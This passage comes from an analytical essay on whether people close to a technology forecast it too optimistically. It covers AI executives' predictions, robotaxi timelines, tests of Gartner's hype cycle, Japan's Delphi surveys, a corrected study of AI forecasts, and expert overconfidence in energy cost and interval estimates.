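| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; first paying passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

These forecasts came from companies and their executives. Chris Urmson, the engineer who led Google's self-driving car project, was more careful. He told an audience in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place, because the cars would arrive first where the roads were easy and the weather was good. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, which fits his description well. But a year before that talk he had said he wanted the cars ready before his eleven-year-old son could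 get a driving licence.

Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, according to *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. The median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert's forecast for 2027 was higher, at 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year until then. Mayland thinks the others paid too little attention to regulators and to the work of opening one city at a time.

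### Laboratory heads on intelligence, code and jobs

In December 2024 Musk, who also runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. It had not done so by March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, and the leading models scored under 1%.

The models caught up within months. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Musk's date was wrong, but anyone who concluded from the March scores that such abilities were still far off would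 also have been wrong.

Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher who heads Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. That autumn, Google reported that AI was writing about half of its code. In October, Amodei said AI was already writing 90% of the code on many teams at Anthropic. He seems to have taken a fair forecast for his own company and applied it to all the others. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was months early for firms like his own. But writing code is only part of a programmer's job, as reading scans is only part of a radiologist's.

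In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The American rate was still below 5% in early 2026, but his forecast runs until 2030. Musk went further in August 2025, calling someone's estimate that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 "about right". The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued.

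*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence on jobs and finds it mixed. One American study found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was largely unrelated to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

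Not everyone in the AI industry shares the forecasts of laboratory heads. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel included 76 people from the industry, 20 of them at five leading companies. Overall, their forecasts were similar to those of the economists and policy researchers. The public usually expected less progress than these experts did.

### Capability and use

These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will change work and the economy. Hinton's forecast fits this pattern, and the Metaculus results partly fit it. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey that further tests the pattern, because its 421 respondents forecast both kinds of outcome for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

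| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

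The forecasts of capability were fairly good, with one clear underestimate. The forecast of revenue, a measure of use, was too low by almost half, which is the opposite of what the pattern predicts. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. The respondents underestimated revenue even though they were among the most optimistic forecasters, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

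The use of AI evidently spreads at very different speeds. A company can subscribe to a language model in minutes, while a robotaxi firm needs cars, depots and permits for each city. Forecasts of capability have also been too high for physical tasks such as folding laundry, and the driverless cars of 2020 failed partly because they couldn't yet drive well enough without supervision. Forecasts have most often been too low for tasks that a computer can do entirely by itself and that someone can easily check, such as mathematics and programming. They have been too high where a machine has to act in the physical world or where many other people have to change how they work. This revised pattern fits the cases better, but it was drawn from those same cases, so it still needs testing on new ones.

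One early result supports the experts' higher forecast. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

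Economists expect the gap between AI's capability and its economic effect to last. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 but the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts. The economists gave a 14% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030, and expected growth of only about 3.5% if it did.

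The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, lists the economists' reasons for caution. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations and data centres take years to build. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, since none ever has. The economists gave these answers before the proofs of autumn 2026, and nobody can score their growth forecasts until 2030.

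## Do technologies follow the hype cycle? The tests

When a new technology disappoints, its supporters can reply that important technologies usually go through a slump before they succeed. Supporters of cryptocurrency have used the hype cycle this way after crashes, and technologists did the same for AI when investors grew nervous in 2024. The strength of this reply depends on how often slumps end in recovery. Unless they usually do, the hype cycle gives little reason to dismiss a slump as evidence that insiders overrated the technology.

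Jackie Fenn drew the curve in 1995 as an analyst at Gartner, which sells companies advice about which technologies to buy. She based the names of its stages on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's allegory of a journey to heaven. Gartner's analysts have since placed nearly 2,000 technologies on more than 100 charts.

### Five stages and two curves

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) is the fullest early account. It describes five stages, with rough figures for how many potential users have adopted the technology at each.

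| Stage | What happens | Share of potential users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually before there is a usable product | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply and sell expensive first products, but most companies only watch | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
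| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear, and users learn where the technology works | Under 5%, rising to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream companies begin to adopt it | About 30% and rising |

Gartner gets this shape by combining two curves. The first is a bell curve of expectations, which rise with publicity and fall with disappointment. The second is an S-curve of technical maturity, which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The bell curve produces the peak, and the S-curve produces the later recovery. The trough comes between them, when expectations have faded and technical maturity has barely begun to rise. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a history of an earlier wave of AI, notes that researchers have "only sketchily articulated" how the two curves affect each other.

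Critics object that expectations and maturity are different things and can't share an axis. This matters because the choice of units can create or remove the trough. In the invented example below, an analyst scores both from 0 to 100 and adds the scores. The total peaks in year 2, falls until year 4 and then recovers. If the analyst scores the same expectations from 0 to 5 instead, the total rises every year.

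| Year | Expectations (0–100) | Maturity (0–100) | Total | Total with expectations scored 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 62 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 105 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Gartner's analysts also change what they measure partway along the cycle, though they don't add up scores like this. According to Linden and Fenn, they place a young technology mainly by how much hype surrounds it, and an older one more by its maturity, performance and adoption. The vertical axis was labelled "visibility" in 2003, but in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) it measures expectations. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, criticise the research literature for switching between the same two measures.

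A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing one quantity, such as the number of news stories, and checking whether it rises, falls and rises again. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) shows that a simple mathematical model can generate this pattern when science is the main source of a new technology. The model doesn't show how often real technologies follow the pattern, and the paper reports that researchers had so far had little success in verifying the cycle.

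### The exceptions Gartner allows

The 2003 report says that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because human nature stays the same while technologies change. It also describes many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies work, but too few people want them, so they stay in the trough for years. Others become "extinct" when a competitor overtakes them, and others shrink to niche uses, as expert systems did.

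These observations are sensible, but together they cover almost anything a technology could do. If it recovers, it followed the cycle, if it never slumps, it was fast-track, and if it never recovers, it was a ghost or went extinct. So no single technology can refute the model. Researchers can still test the claim that most technologies follow the cycle by counting how many go through all five stages. They can also test the timetable, which Linden and Fenn put at five to eight years for a normal technology.

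The idea was more modest before Gartner adopted it. In 1992 Howard Fosdick, whom Linden and Fenn credit with noticing that hype precedes maturity, published a graph in which publicity for a technology peaked well before the technology became useful. He wanted to help computer departments tell which technologies would survive and did not assume that all would, whereas Fenn's curve includes a recovery.

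### What Dedehayir and Steinert found

*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) is the most careful academic test. Dedehayir and Steinert first reviewed published research and found 23 results from studies that looked for a hype cycle. In nine of these, the original researchers believed they had seen a complete cycle, but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four.

Even on the more generous count, only nine of the 23 results showed the full pattern, and on the stricter count only four did. Two sets of researchers disagreed about the other five, which suggests that people easily see the hype cycle in an ambiguous line. The 23 results aren't a random sample, and the bias could run either way. Researchers looking for hype probably chose technologies known for it, which would make the cycle look too common. But some of the studies may have ended before a recovery had time to happen,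 which would make it look too rare.

Dedehayir and Steinert then turned to Gartner's own records and followed 46 energy technologies through its reports from 2003 to 2009. On average the technologies advanced by 0.23 stages a year. At that speed, five stages would take about 22 years, compared with Gartner's five to eight. (Getting from the first stage to the fifth takes only four moves, which would be about 17 years, still more than twice as long as promised.)

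This is strong evidence against the normal timetable, at least for energy, but weaker evidence against the model as a whole. Linden and Fenn had allowed one or two decades for "long-fuse" technologies, including those that need new infrastructure or face regulation, as most energy technologies do. They gave fuel cells as an example. The records also cover only six years, in which the average technology would have advanced by about 1.4 stages, so the figure of 22 years is an extrapolation.

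Two other findings are harder for Gartner to explain. Some technologies first appeared on the charts at the last stage, so the analysts had never recorded a peak or a trough for them. Outside energy, the smartphone similarly first appeared on the slope of enlightenment, in 2006, without having passed through the peak. Many other technologies vanished from the lists. Some had presumably failed, but others may have been renamed or become parts of other products, and the charts don't show which.

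Dedehayir and Steinert also counted news stories about tidal power, coal gasification (turning coal into gas before using it) and solar power, as a check that didn't depend on Gartner's analysts. Such a count can show whether attention peaked when the technology was at the peak on the charts, but not why, because stories about bankruptcies count as much as stories about breakthroughs.

Dedehayir and Steinert concluded that Gartner's reports didn't match the model they were supposed to illustrate. They didn't reject the idea of hype, but proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies grow, without assuming that all three will occur.

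*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from 2020 work by Kaivo-oja on 151 emerging technologies. Most of them reportedly followed "the general structure" of the cycle and went through all five stages before they were widely accepted. This is hard to reconcile with four complete cycles out of 23. Much depends on what counts as following the general structure and whether the sample included technologies that never became widely accepted.

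### Twenty years of charts

In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found nothing useful and did one himself, as he explains in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The model was then 21 years old. Mullany had spent two decades bringing software products to market, so he was an insider and had no obvious reason to run down new technology.

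The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace. "Emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed almost ready, then took decades longer to mature. Mullany's own firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". Across all the charts, Mullany counted more than 200 technologies, more than 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful started early in the cycle and moved through it even roughly as predicted. He named cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink.

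The charts also missed some technologies. *Worth Reading* (2020), a networking blog's summary of the review, lists among its lessons that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream, and that others made progress when nobody was looking. A technology that succeeds without much attention is a counterexample to the hype cycle, but a study of hyped technologies will tend to leave it out.

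Mullany's review mixes the question of whether Gartner's analysts are good at placing technologies on the cycle with the question of whether technologies really rise, slump and recover. A technology could follow the cycle perfectly while the analysts put it in the wrong place every year or left it off the chart. Mullany has good evidence that the analysts often misjudged. His evidence about the technologies themselves is less direct, because a technology that disappears from the chart may still be doing well.

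The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which collected Gartner's data and extended Mullany's work, produced the most quoted numbers. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

Together, the two estimates imply that about half of technologies never go through the trough, assuming that both estimates describe the same technologies and that every technology that climbs out of the trough ends up in wide use. Out of 100 technologies, 20 complete the cycle. These are the four in ten that recover from the trough, so about 50 must have fallen into it and 30 must have stayed there. Of the other 50, some became popular without a slump, and the rest faded without much of a boom.

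The Economist quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania warning that the data are "vibe-based" and hard to draw definite conclusions from. "Do not rise again" can also only mean that they hadn't risen by 2024, which gave a technology that slumped in 2021 three years to recover. Given how slowly the energy technologies moved, some of the technologies that appear to have failed are probably just taking longer to recover. On the other hand, any technology on a Gartner chart has already attracted attention and some investment, so the odds for new ideas in general are presumably worse.

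Deciding what counts as a cycle also takes judgement. The Economist describes cloud computing as a steady climb without a boom or a crash, and lists home 3D printers among the booms that faded. Mullany counted both cloud computing and 3D printing among his few examples of technologies that followed the cycle. He relied on where Gartner had placed them, while The Economist was describing how people adopted them. Industrial 3D printing also did much better than the home kind. If careful readers can disagree about technologies this familiar, an estimate of "a fifth" could easily have been a tenth or a third.

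### How the charts get made

Researchers' interviews with Gartner's analysts give further reason to be careful with data from the charts, because the placements are considered opinions rather than measurements. Analysts decide where each technology goes by discussion, drawing on sales forecasts, conversations with clients, and sometimes Google Trends. One described 50 or 60 colleagues "debating and infighting" over a single chart.

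Some of the rules also shape the results. One analyst said "we never go backwards", because moving a technology to an earlier position would amount to admitting a mistake. Analysts have broken this rule at least twice, moving two technologies on Gartner's AI chart back in 2024 after moving them forward in 2023. But as long as analysts mostly follow it, the charts will show technologies advancing whether or not they are.

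At least one hype cycle chart now keeps each technology for no more than three years, to make room for new ones. A technology moving at the speed of Dedehayir and Steinert's energy sample would cover about 0.7 of a stage in that time. Because of this limit, someone repeating their study on such a chart would find almost no complete cycles and many disappearances.

The charts can also influence the technologies they describe. Analysts said that suppliers sometimes change their plans in response to a chart, and that some large American banks had used the charts to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. A technology might therefore lose customers because Gartner places it in the trough. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

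### Stories of recovery

Most people who find the hype cycle convincing probably have the railways or the internet in mind. The Economist recounts both booms. In nineteenth-century Britain, investors including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought railway shares and created a bubble. After the crash, the companies used the capital they had raised to finish the network. In the 1990s, investors created a similar bubble around the internet. The crash of 2000 brought down 135 large dot-com companies, but by then telecoms firms had laid the fibre-optic cables that the later internet needed.

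These recoveries are real, and one plausible mechanism is that a bubble can pay for equipment that outlasts it. But they are a biased sample. Mullany thought the typical technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that people believe it does because they remember the successes and unconsciously recall their own predictions as better than they were. The examples behind Amara's law are biased in the same way.

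The Economist's estimates show how much difference this makes. They imply that of every 50 technologies that slump, 20 recover. Someone who looks back at the technologies now in wide use and picks out those that once slumped will find only those 20, and conclude that slumps are temporary. An observer during the slump should put the chance of recovery at about 40%, before considering anything particular to the technology.

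That figure implies that most slumps are permanent but 40% end in recovery, so neither promoters nor sceptics can assume they know how a slump will end. An apparent slump may also not be a real one. The Economist reported in 2024 that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year, and that AI-related shares had fallen 10% from their peak. This looked like the start of a trough, but by the end of 2025 the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was nearly five times what it had been a year earlier.

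### Gartner's case for a practical guide

Gartner can reply that it never meant the curve to be a law of nature. Fenn has described the original message as "adopter beware", a warning to companies about to buy a technology because everybody was talking about it. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a 2026 study of how companies use such charts, traces how the message later widened to include the opposite mistake of giving up on a useful technology because it had gone out of fashion.

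The exact shape of the cycle hardly matters for this purpose, because a company needs to know only that publicity is a poor guide to whether a product is ready. The nuclear orders of the 1960s, the expert systems of the 1980s and the blockchain pilots of the 2010s all support that. Gartner also asks clients to consider how much risk they can bear, and advises aggressive companies to try technologies early and conservative ones to wait for proof. Gartner now says that a technology often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle, "but some fall off along the way". In its general description of the model, investment continues in the trough only if suppliers improve their products.

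Advice about timing needs more than this. A company that buys in the trough to get ahead of its competitors is betting on a recovery. Suppose it spends $1 million on each of ten technologies in the trough, four recover, and the other six return nothing. Each of the four must return at least $2.5 million for the company to break even. That may be a good bet, but only because the company expects large gains from the winners, since it can't count on every technology to follow the curve and recover.

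The stages are also hard to identify while they are happening. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and that more than 60% expect to do so within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. By the adoption figures in the 2003 report, 17% would put agents well up the slope of enlightenment, but the same report describes mass cancellations as part of the trough. The forecasts are more useful than a position on the curve, because anyone will be able to check them in 2028.

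### Attention is not belief

Even a perfect test of the hype cycle would not show whether insiders overrate their own technology. Shi and Herniman find that researchers have mostly tried to confirm that the cycle exists, using patents, media coverage or online searches. Gartner's charts record its analysts' opinions. None of these sources records what builders or investors believed.

Press attention to a technology can fall sharply while insiders' belief in it stays the same. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories a month about a technology and only 20 a month a year later, while the engineers working on it keep giving it a 70% chance of being in wide use within ten years. If 70% is too high, the engineers are as overconfident in the trough as they were at the peak, and a graph of news stories wouldn't show it.

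Something like this happened with fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or other fuels without burning them. Annegret Ruef and Jochen Markard (2010), in *What happens after a hype?*, studied fuel cells for supplying heat and power to buildings and found that expectations persisted after media attention fell from its peak. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, looked at hydrogen and fuel cells more widely. They argue that the hype led people to compete on real innovation as well as on promises, and that the later disappointment hurt some parts of the field much more than others. A single hype curve for fuel cells would hide these differences between attention and expectations and between parts of the field.

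Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared three other cases: internet telephone calls, gene therapy, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that are very cold but much easier to reach than those earlier superconductors needed. They concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot". How well a field copes with disappointment depends partly on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, people may give up on a particular gene therapy trial but still expect the field to succeed, or lose faith in the field but still believe that medicine needs a way to repair faulty genes.

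Three cases are too few to show which kinds of technology recover, and van Lente and his co-authors call their work a first step towards a theory. But the later history of gene therapy fits their point about levels. A patient's death in a 1999 trial badly damaged the field, but researchers carried on, and American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. The field's builders had been too early, though for nearly two decades someone judging by the headlines would have thought them deluded.

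People's statements are better evidence of what they believe than a count of stories, because they show who expressed hope or pessimism. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs (2012), who collected several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three biofuel technologies they examined. But people with something to sell may keep their doubts or enthusiasm out of public statements, as Steve Jobs did with his doubts about the Segway's design.

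The choice of measure can reverse the answer. In the 1970s, for example, forecasts about AI showed a trough while the number of researchers boomed. The best data would come from asking the same insiders for dated forecasts every few years and recording whether each was a builder, an executive or an investor. The repeated surveys of AI researchers come close, but they began only in 2016 and leave out most investors.

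One Gartner analyst told interviewers that it is "human nature" to think the things one studies are more advanced than they really are, and that less experienced colleagues moved technologies along the curve too quickly as a result. Gartner's analysts don't build or sell the technologies, so if this is right, familiarity alone can make people too optimistic, even without a financial stake. But this is one person's impression, and testing it would require forecasts on the same question from people who work more and less closely with the technology.

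## Are people closer to a technology more optimistic? Comparative studies

Several studies compare the forecasts of people who work more and less closely with a technology. To show that the closer group is too optimistic, researchers also need a record of what happened next, and most studies don't have one.

Suppose engineers expect a machine in 10 years and scientists in nearby fields expect it in 30. If it arrives after 12 years, the engineers were slightly too optimistic and the other scientists much too pessimistic. If it takes 60 years, both groups were far too optimistic, and the other scientists share 30 of the engineers' 50 years of error. A researcher who calls the engineers "over-optimistic" before the outcome is known is assuming that the machine will arrive later than they expect.

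### Self-rated experts in Germany and Austria

In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers the same questions in two or more rounds. Before each new round, the organisers show the panel a summary of its earlier answers, and some experts then move towards the majority. Organisers often also ask respondents how well they know each topic, which gives researchers a rough measure of how close each respondent is to the technology.

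Tichy (2002) used this measure on a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998 in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004. The more respondents said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. They were especially hopeful that an innovation would succeed, that it was really new, and that it offered a chance at commercial leadership.

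The effect was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones (new ways of arranging work). Tichy attributes this to the experts' involvement in their fields and says they underestimate how hard it is to put ideas into practice and get people to adopt them. This seems plausible, because knowing a technology well doesn't help much in predicting whether thousands of offices or hospitals will change their routines.

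Despite its title, the study measures disagreement. Tichy reports no comparison of the forecasts with outcomes, and the Austrian forecasts were only four years old when the working paper appeared. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and a generally confident person may rate both their knowledge and a technology's prospects highly. That would produce the same correlation even if knowledge had no effect on optimism.

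Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less about the field. Japanese researchers who analysed their country's fifth survey had concluded in 1997 that panels of only experts would be more reliable.

### What became of Japan's forecasts

Japan has the longest record for checking such surveys. Its government has run a large Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking when hundreds of possible developments will happen over the next 30 years. Panels of experts later judged whether each one had happened. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey, and the numbers of topics come from Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

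| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

About 70% of the topics had come true, most of them only in part. The panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because they often couldn't say exactly when something had happened. A development that experts expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. Not every unrealised topic is a failed forecast, since the fifth survey looked ahead to 2020 and the panels judged it around 2010.

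The share of full successes fell from 28% to 10% over the five surveys. Experts may have become more over-optimistic, but Yokoo also notes that later surveys included more questions about basic science, which may take longer to resolve.

Some of the missed forecasts were clearly too hopeful. In every survey, experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body within about 15 to 20 years, and each time they moved the date later. In the fifth survey, they expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. They also expected a worldwide network by 2004 using ISDN, a way of sending data over telephone lines. The panel counted this forecast as unrealised because a different technology was adopted instead, although people did get the worldwide data connections that ISDN was supposed to provide.

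Experts could also be too pessimistic. In the sixth survey, they predicted that cloning farm animals from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in that way. Yokoo blames the survey method, because reporting the middle answer can hide a minority who expect a breakthrough.

The judges were specialists, who may have been generous about what counts as partial success. The same institute's more recent *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) first looked for public evidence that a development had happened and polled experts only on topics that evidence couldn't settle.

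These checks come close to measuring error, but they don't separate the people closest to each technology from the rest. Scoring the specialists' original answers separately, with dates, would do that. It would be worth doing for Germany too, since the German survey Tichy used took most of its questions from Japan's fifth survey.

### The spreadsheet error

The best-known comparison of experts and non-experts on AI reported no difference between them. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions dating back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

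Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones. Of the expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expertise didn't help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, later noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that someone had probably misread the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. The column marked predictions that rested on an expert's say-so instead of a model or an argument, and it contained exactly 62 of them.

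Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article about Shakey the robot, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown by occupation. It separates people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers.

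| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| **All** | **36%** | **22%** |

AGI researchers now look much more optimistic than their colleagues, but the samples are tiny. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, which would make the 13% for "everyone else" one forecast out of eight. With groups that small, a gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at least as large as the one in the table would appear about one time in nine if the two groups held the same views.

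The futurists also don't fit well with the idea that optimism increases with closeness to a technology. Most of them weren't building AI, yet they were nearly as optimistic as the people who were, and more optimistic than ordinary AI researchers.

The new breakdown, like the old one, measures only disagreement. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate argument for distrusting experts on this question, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Researchers who study expertise have found that people judge well when similar problems come up often and they soon learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting human-level AI had that kind of feedback. This is a reason to expect large errors from AI researchers, but the errors could be in either direction. AI's progress in 2025 and 2026 has made the early dates look less implausible than they did when Grace published the correction.

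### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to score. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from specialists, and the others came from simple formulas that extend past trends. One such formula is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. With a 20% fall per doubling, three doublings cut the cost to about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

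The specialists and the formulas were both too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the middle forecasts from both were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The formulas came closer than the specialists for five of the six, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. By the definitions used here, the specialists were both overconfident and too pessimistic.

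Six technologies are a small sample, and the same policies and market forces affected many of them, so the forecast errors aren't independent. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead. But forecasts for solar power and batteries have shown the same pattern elsewhere, and in 2025 *Clean technology cost projections* described many of them as still too pessimistic.

Meng's team compared specialists with formulas rather than with other people, so a survey of wind power specialists comes closer to testing the effect of expertise. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) asked 163 specialists how far the cost of wind electricity would fall. A smaller group that the researchers had identified as leading experts was more optimistic than the rest. The leading experts expected the cost of onshore wind to fall by 27% between 2014 and 2030,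 and the others expected 24%. For offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, the figures were 35% and 29%.

By 2019, five years into those sixteen, the cost of onshore wind had already fallen by 28–36% and the cost of offshore wind by 28–49%. The survey had told respondents to ignore changes such as cheaper loans and steel, but these explain only a small part of the forecasting error. For offshore wind, the leading experts were more accurate than the others. For onshore wind, people with a broad knowledge of the market or of whole wind farms forecast better than those who knew single components. The most accurate respondents also tended to give wider ranges. So some of the people who knew most about wind power were both more optimistic and more accurate than their colleagues.

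In the 2022 forecasting tournament, similar optimism made specialists' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Specialists' optimism seems to help when a technology is improving quickly and hurt when it isn't, but forecasters have to guess in advance which case applies.

Specialists may be better at judging how complex their technology is than at predicting its costs, which can be estimated from the record of similar technologies instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each one had to be customised, rather than what the technology would cost in future. They matched the answers to the rates at which costs had fallen for similar technologies. When they tested this method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated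 solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with the actual past costs by 83–100%.

### Closer to the truth and just as overconfident

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, ran an experiment that separates knowledge from overconfidence. They asked 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, the same 40 questions. Half were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and ignorant of the other. This made it hard to mistake differences in age or education between the groups for an effect of expertise.

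For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On questions whose answers were percentages, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41% of the time, so both groups were overconfident by about the same amount.

Experts and novices reached this result in different ways, however. Suppose the true answer is 40%, a novice gives a range of 46–74%, and an expert gives 43–57%. The middle of the expert's range is 10 points off, against 20 for the novice, but the expert's range is also half as wide, so both miss. Experts' extra knowledge made their ranges more precise but no more likely to contain the true answer. On questions with plain quantities for answers, experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36% for novices.

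In a second experiment, other students guessed these results. They expected experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time, but the real figure was 44%. Their guesses about novices were much closer. If the public makes the same mistake, it will trust an expert's range far more than it should, even if the expert's best guess is the best available.

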